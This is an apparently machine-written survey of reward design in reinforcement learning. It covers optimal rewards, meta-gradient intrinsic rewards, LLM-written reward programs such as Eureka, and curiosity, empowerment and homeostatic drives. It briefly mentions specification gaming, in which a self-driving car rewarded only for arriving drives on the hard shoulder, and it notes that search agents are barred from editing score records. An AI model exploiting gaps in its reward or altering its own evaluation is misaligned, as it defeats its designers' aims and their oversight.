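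In another experiment, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, an effect the bird's model could not represent. With the best reward, the bird ate 81 worms instead of 34. The dark-room reward and the fan reward also worked well when Sorg and colleagues swapped them, which suggests that a reward can be fitted to a type of limitation and not just to one grid.

All of these worlds were built to expose a particular weakness. The fifth experiment used a standard test problem instead, in which an agent learns to swing a jointed arm above a line. A reward for the height of the arm's tip improved learning at every setting except the one with the crudest value function.

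### A reward that reverses the designer's preference

The limitation can simply be a short life. In an experiment by Sorg, a designer values each worm an agent eats at 0.04 and each fish at 1. Worms are easy to get. To eat a fish, the agent has to pick up a worm and carry it across the grid without eating it, and learning to do this takes about 12,000 steps.

For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit, so the best reward function strongly rewarded worms and strongly penalised fish, the opposite of the designer's ranking. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, it rewarded fish and penalised worms. An agent whose reward kept the designer's ranking benefited from fishing only if its lifetime was at least about 40,000 steps.

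So an observer can't infer the outer objective from the reward function, even when that function is the best one available. Someone who saw only the reward for a 20,000-step life would wrongly conclude that the designer wanted the agent to avoid fish.

The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels had made a similar argument about people. As Singh and colleagues report it, an agent that fully understood the world would do best with the single goal of having as many descendants as possible. Real creatures lack that understanding, which would explain why they evolved to value eating and sex as well. The same argument can explain why people still fear a snake after being told it is harmless. Anyone can misidentify a snake, and the mistake can kill them before they learn from it.

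### Whether the search is worth its cost

Trying out 54,000 reward functions takes a lot of computing, and the designer might do better to use it for a less limited agent. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, tested this by counting the search as part of the agent's own computing time. One part of their agent chose actions, while another part adjusted the reward that guided those choices. They compared it with an ordinary agent that had the same computing time per decision and used all of it for planning.

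In a small foraging world, the divided agent did better than the ordinary agent when each decision had less than about 0.22 milliseconds. With more time, the ordinary agent could plan far enough ahead to do better, as expected from the argument about unlimited agents. In the board game Othello, adjusting the reward nearly doubled the time per decision at one setting, but the divided agent still won more for equal computing time. In a taxi-driving task, however, one version of the method did poorly when the agent also had to learn how its world worked. Later methods search for rewards more efficiently by following gradients or by having language models write reward functions as code.

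The divided agent sets its own reward in a sense, but the part that sets it learns from outcomes the designer specified, such as wins, worms or delivered passengers.

### Is curiosity a different kind of reward from hunger?

Singh and colleagues think their experiments support the view that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards lie on a continuum, where activities differ only in how directly they lead to evolutionary success. The same search yields rewards for eating, drinking, playing with boxes and exploring, with no mathematical distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic ones.

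Their own simulations don't fit this scale well. The 2009 paper calls the reward for water "extrinsic" and the reward for opening boxes "intrinsic", but neither activity adds to fitness, and the animal must do both before it can eat. When food is available throughout, opening a box comes one step before a meal, while drinking is followed by a walk across the grid. Judged by directness, opening boxes should be the more extrinsic. The labels seem to reflect how we would describe these activities in a real animal, where thirst is a bodily need and opening boxes looks like play.

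What a reward depends on doesn't separate intrinsic from extrinsic rewards either. The recency reward depends on the agent's own history and the dark-room penalty on its own prediction errors, whereas food is out in the world. Singh and colleagues accept that intrinsic rewards typically depend on the agent itself, and they offer a good explanation. An animal's body and brain change less from one generation to the next than its surroundings do, so it is natural for an inherited reward to depend on them. But hunger also depends on the animal's inner state, even though food is an external reward.

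The negative half of their conclusion is therefore better supported than the positive half. The experiments give no reason to think that curiosity needs a special mechanism, but they don't establish a single scale from hunger to curiosity.

### Where the fitness function comes from

All of these results take the fitness function as given. Singh and colleagues counted each meal as 1 unit of fitness and described this as a stand-in for reproductive success. Sorg assumes that designers know what they want and sets aside the problem of finding out. Sorg's example of that problem is a designer who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and penalises it for crashing, then finds it driving on the hard shoulder because the reward doesn't penalise that. The optimal reward problem explains why a car might need a reward that differs from its designer's goal, but it doesn't help a designer who has the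 goal wrong.

One could ask for a further standard for choosing the fitness function, and then another for choosing that standard. The strongest case for stopping at the fitness function is in Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which describes animals, companies and some AI systems as having two levels. A fast inner process learns from frequent but possibly misleading signals, and a slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, removes whatever doesn't work in the end.

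The outer process is a poor way to learn, because a company that goes bankrupt gets only one bit of information about millions of decisions and can't tell which of them caused the failure. Its advantage is that enthusiasm inside the company can't change the result. A firm can celebrate its number of daily users for years, but it eventually has to make a profit to survive.

Gwern illustrates this with DeepMind's agents that played capture the flag in the video game Quake. During matches, each agent learned from internal rewards for events such as taking a flag, which happen often enough to learn from. But an agent could collect plenty of these rewards while neglecting its teammates and losing the match. So after each round of matches, the system used the wins and losses to replace weaker agents in a population of 30 with copies of stronger ones, altering the copies' internal rewards among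 other things. Without this selection for winning, the agents might have settled into playing for themselves.

Pain has a similar role in the essay, as a check that people can't simply overrule to pursue their plans. Engineers once built gloves and socks for people who couldn't feel pain, to warn them when they were about to injure themselves, but the wearers ignored the warnings. When the engineers added electric shocks, some wearers switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it back on.

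These examples are a good argument for having some standard that the learner can't rewrite. For animals, that standard can be fitness, with no further standard behind it, because nobody has to choose it. Fitness is a record of which animals left descendants. But people wrote the rules of capture the flag, and people also have to choose how to score a self-driving car. Outer selection among cars would correct a reward that produced too few arrivals, but it wouldn't keep the car off the hard shoulder unless somebody had included that in the score.

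## How reward functions are learned by gradient or written as code

Singh and colleagues found the best reward for their box-opening animal by trying 54,000 candidates. This works when a reward function is a table with a few entries, but not when it is a neural network that takes a video game's screen as input and has more than a million adjustable numbers. One alternative is to calculate how a small change in each number would affect the outer objective, then change all the numbers in the direction that improves it. Another is to train an agent with a reward function that a language model has written as a short program, then ask the model for a better one.

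### A bird that adjusts its own reward

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) let the worm-eating bird improve its reward function during its lifetime. A planner turns a reward function into behaviour by a fixed calculation, so the numbers in the reward function control the bird just as a policy's parameters would. The standard methods for improving a policy therefore also work on those numbers.

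At each step, the bird plans a few moves ahead using its current reward function and gives each action a score. It then picks an action at random, with better odds for higher scores. For each number in the reward function, it calculates whether a slightly higher value would have made that action more likely, and it keeps a fading average of the results, z. When the designer's reward r arrives, each number changes by

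change = α × r × z

where α is a small step size. If a number has recently been steering the bird towards what turned out to be a worm, it goes up.

As in the earlier planning experiment, birds that could plan far enough ahead to reach any worm gained nothing from a different reward. When the reward had a separate number for every action in every situation, birds of all planning depths approached the best possible intake. Sorg and colleagues also gave some birds a faulty model that left out the walls between the corridors. These birds also approached that intake, but took more than ten times as long, and planning further ahead slowed them down.

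A bird with a planning depth of 0 favours whichever action has the highest immediate reward, so its reward function serves as its policy. A learned reward function therefore doesn't necessarily contain anything that a policy couldn't.

### Differentiating through a learning step

The bird's planner was fixed, but most agents today learn their policy. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) derives the gradient for such an agent. The agent's policy has parameters θ, and its intrinsic reward function has parameters η. Each round has two steps.

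First, the policy moves in the direction that raises the total of extrinsic and intrinsic reward:

θ′ = θ + α × d(extrinsic + intrinsic return)/dθ

Second, the algorithm works out how the new policy's extrinsic return would have differed if η had been slightly different. Since η affects the extrinsic return only by changing θ′, the chain rule gives

d(extrinsic return)/dη = d(extrinsic return)/dθ′ × dθ′/dη

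and η moves a step of size β in that direction. This derivative is called a meta-gradient. The second step ignores intrinsic reward, so the reward function can't improve its score just by paying out more.

Suppose the can-collecting robot chooses between the kitchen, which always has one can, and the lobby, which has none. It goes to the kitchen with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. The intrinsic rewards for the kitchen and the lobby, k and l, also start at 0. We set α = 1 and β = 8, and use exact averages instead of sampled trips.

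```
Total return             p(1 + k) + (1 − p)l
Its slope in θ           p(1 − p)(1 + k − l)

Step 1: policy           θ′ = 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25,  so p = 0.562

Step 2: reward           slope of extrinsic return in θ′:
                            0.562 × 0.438 = 0.246
                         effect on θ′ of raising k:  +0.25
                         effect on θ′ of raising l:  −0.25
                         meta-gradient for k:  0.246 × 0.25 = +0.0615
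                         meta-gradient for l:                 −0.0615
                         new k = +0.49,  new l = −0.49
```

In the next round the robot learns from a reward of 1.49 for the kitchen and −0.49 for the lobby. The gap between the rooms is almost twice as large as before, and so is the policy's next step. The probability of choosing the kitchen rises to 0.68, compared with 0.62 without the intrinsic reward.

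In a task this simple, the designer could get the same effect by raising α. In a video game, though, the intrinsic reward can depend on what is on the screen. Zheng and colleagues found that the intrinsic reward for most actions varied a lot during a game.

If neither room had any cans, the slope of the extrinsic return would be zero, and k and l would never change. So the method can make better use of occasional extrinsic rewards, but it can't adjust the intrinsic reward until the agent receives the first one. The derivative also measures the effect of only one update, so it leaves out the benefit of an intrinsic reward for exploration that lowers the score now but raises it a thousand updates later.

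Agents with the learned reward scored higher than ordinary agents on all 15 Atari games in the study, and by more than ten percent on nine of them. But Zheng and colleagues tried 24 combinations of two extra settings and plotted the best results, while the ordinary agents kept their default settings, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

Their other test had no tuning for individual tasks. Five simulated bodies learned to move, and received their extrinsic reward in a lump every 20 steps. The learned intrinsic reward helped four of them and hurt the fifth, a four-legged "ant". In three of the five tasks, a policy trained on the intrinsic reward alone did about as well as one trained on both rewards.

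The agent in this method learns from a reward that keeps changing. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between how fast a reward adapts and how stably the agent learns as an unresolved problem.

### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) returns to the original form of the optimal reward problem, in which a reward function has to work across many lifetimes. Each lifetime starts with a new task and a new agent with a random policy. The agent learns only from the intrinsic reward, and only the reward function carries over to the next lifetime. The reward function is a recurrent network (one with a memory) that takes in everything that has happened in the lifetime so far.

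The algorithm aims to maximise extrinsic reward over the whole lifetime. A lifetime may contain thousands of updates, which is too many to differentiate through, so the algorithm cuts the derivative off after a fixed number of updates. To account for the rest, it learns a value function that estimates the extrinsic reward remaining in that lifetime.

The tasks were small grid worlds, and each has something that a good reward function could learn to exploit:

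| Task | What varies | What the learned reward did |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | The place of an invisible goal, from lifetime to lifetime | Rewarded unvisited places until the agent found the goal, and then only the goal |
| Random ABC | The values of three objects; A can be good or bad, B is never good, C is never bad | Sent the agent to A and C in turn, then back to the better one, and penalised B throughout |
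| Key-Box | As in Random ABC, but the agent needs a key to open the boxes, and everything moves each episode | Led the agent to fetch the key, which is worth nothing in itself |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Began to penalise the current favourite a few episodes before the swap |

In Empty Rooms, the learned reward function developed a novelty bonus that nobody had put there, because exploring helped in that environment. It dropped the bonus once the agent had found the goal, whereas two standard hand-designed curiosity rewards kept drawing the agent away from it. In Key-Box, agents with only the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box. In Non-stationary ABC, an early penalty made the agent's policy less fixed, so the agent switched faster when the values changed.

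Part of this success comes from memory. The reward network can carry information about the objects in Random ABC from one episode to the next, whereas the agent can do so only through slow changes in its policy. Performance was much worse when Zheng and colleagues gave the network only the current step. Unlike a fixed taste for sugar, this reward function uses earlier experience to guide the agent.

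### Knowing what to do and knowing how

Zheng and colleagues think a reward function stores knowledge of what to do, while a policy stores knowledge of how to do it. A visitor with the directions "left, left, right" is lost if a street is closed, but a visitor who knows the aim is to reach the cathedral can find another way. If all the streets are open, the second visitor will take longer than the first.

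To test the idea, they took the reward function learned in Random ABC and used it to train different kinds of agents. Some had their left and right controls swapped, and their up and down controls swapped too. Others had four extra diagonal moves, and others learned by Q-learning, a different algorithm. The reward function helped all of them. MAML and RL², two methods that transfer a policy, did poorly with the swapped controls, and there was no clear way to apply them to the other two cases.

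When nothing changed, however, RL² did better than the learned reward. Its agents could already navigate a grid, whereas an agent given only a learned reward starts with a random policy and has to learn everything else.

The reversed controls caused no trouble because this reward function rewards changes in the agent's state, regardless of which action caused them. The worm-eating bird's reward table assigns rewards to actions, so reversing the bird's controls would make the table useless. Whether a reward function captures "what" or "how" therefore depends on which inputs the designer gives it.

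All these tests took place in grid worlds. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) trained reward functions for a simulated robot arm that reaches, closes doors and presses buttons. It treats the reward function as a second agent whose actions are the rewards, and trains that agent by ordinary reinforcement learning. This avoids differentiating through the arm's learning, so it takes less computation and works with any learning algorithm, but the training signal may be noisier than a meta-gradient.

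New policies had only 4,000 steps, or eight attempts, to learn the same kinds of task with new goal and starting positions. They succeeded more often with the learned reward than with a detailed, human-designed reward. At that stage, the learned reward function received only sparse signals of success or failure, but it had needed the detailed reward earlier as its training score.

### Learning which signals to predict

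The same mathematics can be used to choose what an agent learns to predict. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019) defines a question as asking how much of some signal the agent will encounter from now on, with later amounts discounted. An ordinary value function answers this question for reward, but an agent could also predict how often it will bump into a wall, or how bright one corner of the screen will be.

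One network in the agent produces the signals, and another learns to predict them. The predicting network shares its internal description of the world with the policy, so learning to predict a signal changes the description the policy uses. A meta-gradient then adjusts the signals to make the predictions more useful for the main task. The signals affect what the agent keeps track of, but they aren't rewards, because the agent doesn't try to increase them.

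In the most demanding test, the agent built its description of the world only from answering the questions, not from the main task. It still learned the best policy in two small worlds. In the Atari games tested this way, it eventually did about as well as a strong standard agent, though it learned more slowly. Agents given hand-designed questions learned almost nothing.

Results on 57 Atari games were mixed in a more usual set-up, where the main task also shaped the description. On the ten games where a well-known hand-designed question had helped most, the discovered questions gave large gains on six, small gains on two and losses on two.

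Veeriah and colleagues also measured how the number of updates they differentiated through affected the results. In one of the small worlds, the agent's final policy was useless when they differentiated through only one or two updates. Results generally improved as they included more, but 50 updates worked less well than 25, which they attributed to noise. Including more updates also takes more memory, because the computer has to store a copy of the agent's parameters for each one.

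The learned rewards on Atari had needed only one update, probably because a new reward changes the policy at the next update, while a new question first has to change the agent's description of the world.

### Reward functions as programs

A learned reward network is hard to read. The rewards in Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, are short programs, and GPT-4 wrote them. The model receives a description of the task and the source code of the simulator, and the loop then runs as follows:

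1. The model writes 16 reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy with each of them and scores the policy with a fitness function, such as the success rate.
3. The model receives the best reward function, along with a report of how each of its parts and the fitness score developed during training.
4. It writes 16 new versions, and the loop repeats for five rounds.

Eureka ran the loop five times per task, so it could try up to 400 reward functions. In one task a robot hand has to turn an object to a target position. The model's first version rewarded the right orientation and also took account of the fingers' distance from the object. Revisions changed both formulas and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, which gave

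reward = 0.5 × orientation + 0.3 × finger distance − 0.2 × excess spin

where the first two terms are scores that rise as the hand gets closer to the target and the object.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. On 24 of them, Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. The learning settings had been tuned for the human rewards, so they did not favour Eureka. Without the detailed report in step 3, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

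When Ma and colleagues started the loop from a human-written reward, Eureka improved on it, even when that reward was poor. They suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them. In a few cases, Eureka's reward was negatively correlated with the human one and still worked much better, rather like the reward that penalised fish in Sorg's experiment.

### Every candidate costs a training run

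The only way to evaluate a reward program is to train a policy with it. According to *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026), this takes hours per candidate for robots and power grids, and hundreds of hours for a full search. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the candidates as a tree and decides which branch to extend. It gets better reward programs from relatively small language models but doesn't reduce the need for repeated training.

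Much of this effort is wasted. Li and colleagues examined a tree search of this type on seven robot-hand tasks. Of 684 candidate rewards, 77% neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt, so the model could not learn from their failures.

Their own system gives the search to a language-model agent. The agent can look up every earlier candidate, including its score, training curves and error messages. It keeps notes on what seems to have gone wrong and decides what to try next. With the same number of candidates, it achieved a success rate on robot-hand tasks 29.9% above the average of the methods it was compared with, which is an easier standard to beat than the best of them. The agent can't run the evaluation itself or edit the record of scores, and a fixed schedule determines when it refines the best reward and when it starts afresh.

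Other agents do more of the researcher's job. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes a coding agent that worked on how a simulated four-legged robot walks. Its work included splitting the reward into parts and dealing with faults in the simulator.

### Scores that fall on fresh seeds

Training a policy involves chance, for example in its initial parameters and the situations it meets, and a random seed fixes how these turn out. A reward function may therefore score well in a search because it suits one seed, and do worse on others.

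Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tested for this. Their system, LEARN-Opt, works from a written description of the robot and the task and doesn't need the simulator's code. They ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using one seed for all training during the search, and then retrained with the ten resulting rewards on four fresh seeds. These are the fresh-seed results for three of the tasks, where higher is better:

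| Task | Hand-written reward | Eureka, average of ten | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Robot arm: share of time with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

On all five tasks, the average reward from either LEARN-Opt or Eureka did worse than the hand-written one. LEARN-Opt's rewards also depended on the search seed. Their average was 6.27 for the ant and 0.36 for the drawer on that seed, but 5.30 and 0.15 on fresh seeds. Eureka's averages for these two tasks were slightly higher on fresh seeds.

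The best-of-ten figures look better, but each is the highest of ten scores on the fresh seeds, so they would probably be somewhat lower on another set.

These results suggest that a single small search is unreliable. Cardenoso and Caarls draw the same conclusion and recommend many runs. The results don't contradict Eureka's original success rate, because this version used a much smaller language model and tried only 40 candidates per run.

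Searches without a language model have the same problem. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for a reward of just twelve numbers, which set how much an agent in a grid puzzle gains from seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping it, or operating a door or box. One search drew 120 candidates at random. The other used CMA-ES, which samples candidates around a current best guess and moves the guess towards those that score well. Each candidate's score came from only three training runs on each of two puzzles.

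The three best CMA-ES rewards scored 0.68–0.71 in the search but only 0.50–0.60 in ten fresh runs per puzzle. Metoyer suggests a winner's curse, in which the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. The three best random candidates rose from 0.51–0.61 to 0.62–0.63. CMA-ES therefore lost its apparent lead, but the two groups had different fresh seeds, so this doesn't show that random search is better.

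The chosen CMA-ES reward also helped on a puzzle that was not used in the search. Agents learned the puzzle better with it than with the task reward alone, a standard novelty bonus or the best random candidate. But only 4 of 20 agents solved it reliably, compared with all 20 when the reward included events that a person had picked for that puzzle.

### Who writes the fitness function?

Eureka requires a person to supply the fitness function, but LEARN-Opt has a language model write that too. From the task description, the model defines good performance and writes a program that measures it and ranks the candidate reward functions. The system creates three of these programs and selects the best candidate in each round by a vote among them.

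The search still worked better when people supplied the measure, with the ant's average speed on fresh seeds rising from 5.30 to 7.01, about level with the hand-written reward. Even when no one supplies the measure, LEARN-Opt does not choose its own goal, because a person has told it to make the ant run forward as fast as possible.

A human-written measure can also miss part of what people want. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, once with the usual fitness score guiding the search and once with a person describing in words what to correct. The second runner was a little slower, but its gait was safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 volunteers preferred it.

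On real robots, people may have to show what success looks like. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a coding agent builds a reward function that detects from camera images whether a zip tie is fastened. People provide a few minutes of recordings labelled as successes or failures, and specify how accurate and fast the reward function must be. The agent then tries different image-recognition prompts and thresholds until its program meets those requirements on a separate test set. The agent may study the program's mistakes on the test set, but it can't train on that set or change how the system calculates accuracy.

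## The view that a few built-in drives are enough

LEARN-Opt and Eureka start from a task that a person has described, but infants learn a great deal without being given a task, by grasping, throwing and biting whatever they come across. Perhaps a few fixed, general motives, such as curiosity and hunger, can produce all the reward that an animal or robot needs.

The hard part is writing these motives down as formulas. "Curiosity" could mean several formulas, and some would keep a robot in front of a screen of static forever.

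### Being wrong and getting less wrong

A curious robot needs a world model, which is a component that predicts what the robot will observe after each action. The simplest curiosity reward is the size of the model's error:

reward = distance between the predicted and the actual observation

The model learns from its errors, so a place gradually becomes predictable and stops being rewarding, and the robot moves on. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes this as the robot getting "bored".

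Rewarding prediction error fails when part of the world is random. A robot watching coin tosses will always be wrong half the time, so the reward never runs out. Schmidhuber solved this by rewarding improvement in prediction instead. A second component learns how large the model's error usually is in each situation, and the reward is the drop in this expected error after each new observation. For the coin, the expected error soon settles at one half, and the reward stops.

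Schmidhuber tested this in a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions were predictable and others random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. Random exploration is a weak baseline because it spends as much time on states where the model can't improve as on states where it can, but most systems of the time trained their world models this way.

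Psychologists had proposed many other accounts of curiosity. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, argued that these accounts were too vague to program and sometimes inconsistent. Their follow-up, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, gives a formula for each of the main accounts.

To see how much the choice of formula matters, suppose a robot has three things to do. It has mastered opening and closing its gripper, so its prediction error there is 0.02 throughout. It is learning how a ball rolls, and its error has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5. It can also watch leaves blowing in the wind, where its error is always 0.9. With all constants set to 1, four of the formulas give these rewards:

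| What the rule rewards | Gripper | Ball | Leaves | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity: 1/error | 50 | 1.25 rising to 2 | 1.1 | Gripper |
| Prediction error | 0.02 | 0.8 falling to 0.5 | 0.9 | Leaves |
| Medium error: e^−(error − 0.6)² | 0.71 | 0.96 rising to 0.99 | 0.91 | Ball |
| Learning progress: earlier error − later error | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Ball |

The medium-error rule follows an old idea in psychology, that people like things that are neither too familiar nor too strange. The robot picks the ball here only because the target of 0.6 suits this example. With a target of 0.9 it would watch the leaves, and with 0.1 it would play with its gripper. Oudeyer and Kaplan point out that an engineer has to guess the target, and that a single target may not suit every activity.

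Learning progress needs no target. When the robot's predictions about the ball stop improving, the reward stops too, and the robot tries something else.

But the robot has to compare errors from the same or similar situations. Suppose it subtracts its current error from its error a minute ago. If it turns from the leaves to a blank white wall, which it can predict almost perfectly, its error drops from 0.9 to about 0.02. It gets a reward of about 0.88, nearly three times what it got for learning about the ball, although it has learned nothing. Schmidhuber's version avoids this by comparing the errors for the same situation just before and just after the model learns from it. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe another version, in which the robot groups similar situations and tracks the average error in each group.

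In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues tested learning progress as a reward on a real robot. The robot's activities became more complex over time, in a developmental sequence that nobody had programmed.

A robot rewarded for learning progress can still miss things worth learning. If its first thousand attempts at a skill bring no improvement, the reward can't distinguish the skill from noise, and the robot has no reason to keep trying until it improves.

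### Novelty and the television

Another kind of curiosity reward is a bonus for states the agent has rarely visited. A common formula, listed in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), is

reward = 1/√N

where N is the number of visits so far. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Novelty differs from surprise. If the kitchen light fails to come on, the dark kitchen may surprise a robot that has been there on many nights, but it isn't new.

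Counting visits doesn't work when the agent sees through a camera, because it rarely receives exactly the same image twice. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues addressed this problem with random network distillation. Two neural networks receive each image. The first has random parameters and never learns, so its output is an arbitrary but fixed code for the image. The second learns to predict that code. Its predictions are good for images like those it has trained on and bad for unfamiliar ones, so its error can serve as the novelty bonus.

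The method became known for its results on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to get past several hazards before scoring any points. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents had scored almost nothing. Agents with the new bonus beat the average human score without having seen a person play. Later methods have scored far higher.

In another study from the same year, Burda and colleagues showed that noise can distract a curious agent. Their agents searched a simulated maze for a goal and received prediction error as an intrinsic reward. When the experimenters added a television to the maze and an action that changed the channel at random, the agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly, because changing channels was an endless source of prediction errors.

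Random network distillation removes one cause of the problem, because the code the second network must predict depends only on the image already on the screen, not on which channel comes next. But a television that never ran out of new images would still provide novelty. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) argues more generally that noisy parts of an environment are a reliable source of both surprise and novelty.

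Information gain deals with the noise more directly. It rewards the agent according to how much an observation changes its world model. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), give formulas for both surprise and information gain:

surprise = −ln P(what happened)

information gain = KL(old model ‖ new model)

P is the probability that the agent's model gave to the outcome, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In their simulations there are 100 places, and an agent starts out thinking that an untried action could lead to any of them with equal probability. For an action that in fact always leads to the same place, the formulas give:

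| Attempt | Surprise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.6 | 0.65 |
| 2nd | 0.68 | 0.058 |
| 10th | 0.10 | 0.0005 |

Both rewards fade as the agent learns. If an action instead leads to one of four places at random, information gain still fades to zero, because the agent eventually learns that each place has a one-in-four chance. But surprise settles at an average of about 1.4, so an agent rewarded for surprise will keep repeating the action.

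### Counting options in a corridor and a room

Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, rewards an agent for being in a position to affect what happens next. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry about the state that follows:

empowerment = max [H(next state) − H(next state, given the action)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions. The first term is large when many things could happen next. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the agent has chosen an action. If every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

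Suppose an agent can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. In a narrow east-west corridor, walls block it from moving north or south, so after one step it can be in any of three places. In the middle of a large open room, it can be in any of five.

| Steps ahead | Corridor | Open room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 places, 1.6 bits | 5 places, 2.3 bits |
| 2 | 5 places, 2.3 bits | 13 places, 3.7 bits |
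| 10 | 21 places, 4.4 bits | 221 places, 7.8 bits |

An agent rewarded for empowerment would therefore leave the corridor for the room. It wouldn't seek out randomness, because if every action led to a random neighbouring place, the two terms in the formula would be equal and empowerment would be zero.

But the formula doesn't measure whether the options are useful. A television with a remote control that reliably selects any of 100 channels offers 6.6 bits in a single step, compared with 2.3 for the open room. To distract an agent that seeks empowerment, a television has to respond reliably to its remote, unlike the one that distracted Burda's agents, which had to be unpredictable.

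A drive for empowerment can also keep an agent from exploring a world it doesn't yet know. Gruaz and colleagues calculated empowerment from each agent's own estimates. An agent that has never tried the actions in some place expects the same spread of outcomes from all of them, so it estimates its empowerment there as zero. The agents therefore stayed in places they already knew. With a correct map, they spent most of their time in the room with the most exits.

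Most earlier work on empowerment assumed such a map, and researchers originally designed the measure to guide agents towards control, not exploration. Other results are somewhat more favourable. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) found promising signs that a reward inspired by empowerment also encourages exploration, but not enough evidence to show that it can replace information gain.

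### Keeping the body in balance

In the 1950s some psychologists tried to explain exploration as a drive like hunger. According to Oudeyer and Kaplan, critics objected that exploring doesn't make up for any deficit in the body. Oudeyer and Kaplan instead distinguish the two motives by whether the reward depends on what a signal means. The same formula can compute prediction error from a camera or a microphone. Defining a hunger drive requires specifying which signal is blood sugar and what level is healthy.

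Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn hunger and thirst into a reward function. They describe the body by a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as glucose and temperature. Each has an ideal level, or setpoint, h*. The drive D measures how far the body is from its setpoints, and the reward for any event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

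D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = D before − D after

The constants n and m determine how steeply the drive rises. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, the drive of an animal that lacks only water is the square of the shortage:

| Situation | Drink | Drive before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units short of water | 1 unit | 9 → 4 | 5 |
| 1 unit short of water | 1 unit | 1 → 0 | 1 |
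| 1 unit short of water | 3 units | 1 → 4 | −3 |
| 3 units short of both water and food | 1 unit | 12.7 → 9.8 | 2.9 |

So water is more rewarding when an animal is thirstier, less rewarding when it is hungrier, and unpleasant in excess. Keramati and Gutkin cite animal experiments that fit the first two patterns. Rats work harder for food the longer they have gone without it, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

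They also prove that an animal that collects as much of this reward as possible keeps its body as close as possible to its setpoints. Call the starting drive D₀ and the later ones D₁, D₂ and so on. The discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so as long as γ is below 1, it can raise the total only by making the last bracket, the discounted sum of its future drives, smaller. The proof covers every route that ends at the setpoint.

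The condition on γ is needed to make an animal prefer a safe route to a dangerous one. Suppose the animal starts with a drive of 4. The safe route takes the drive to 2 and then 0, and the dangerous one takes it to 10 and then 0. With γ = 0.9, the safe route earns 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 and the dangerous one earns −6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3. Without discounting, both earn 4, so the animal has no reason to avoid the danger. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards.

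The reward closely resembles the potential-based bonus that makes shaping safe. With −D as the potential, that bonus would be D before − γ × D after, which favours no policy. The actual reward lacks the γ, which leaves a preference for stability when the agent discounts. But the agent needs discounting to seek stability only because it is rewarded for a change in need. If a designer instead penalised it at every step for its current need, it would seek stability with or without discounting. The proof is therefore a weak explanation of why animals discount.

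The theory is better at explaining behaviour that looks wasteful at first. In one experiment, rats received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they received the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned to do the same, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to the setpoint over the whole day.

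An animal can't learn that a lethal temperature is bad by trying it. In another simulation, an agent that started 30 units from its setpoint never went more than 40 units away in a million trials, because it was punished for smaller deviations and turned back. But each action changed its state by only one unit, so it had plenty of warning, unlike an animal at the edge of a cliff.

### Sweet drinks and full stomachs

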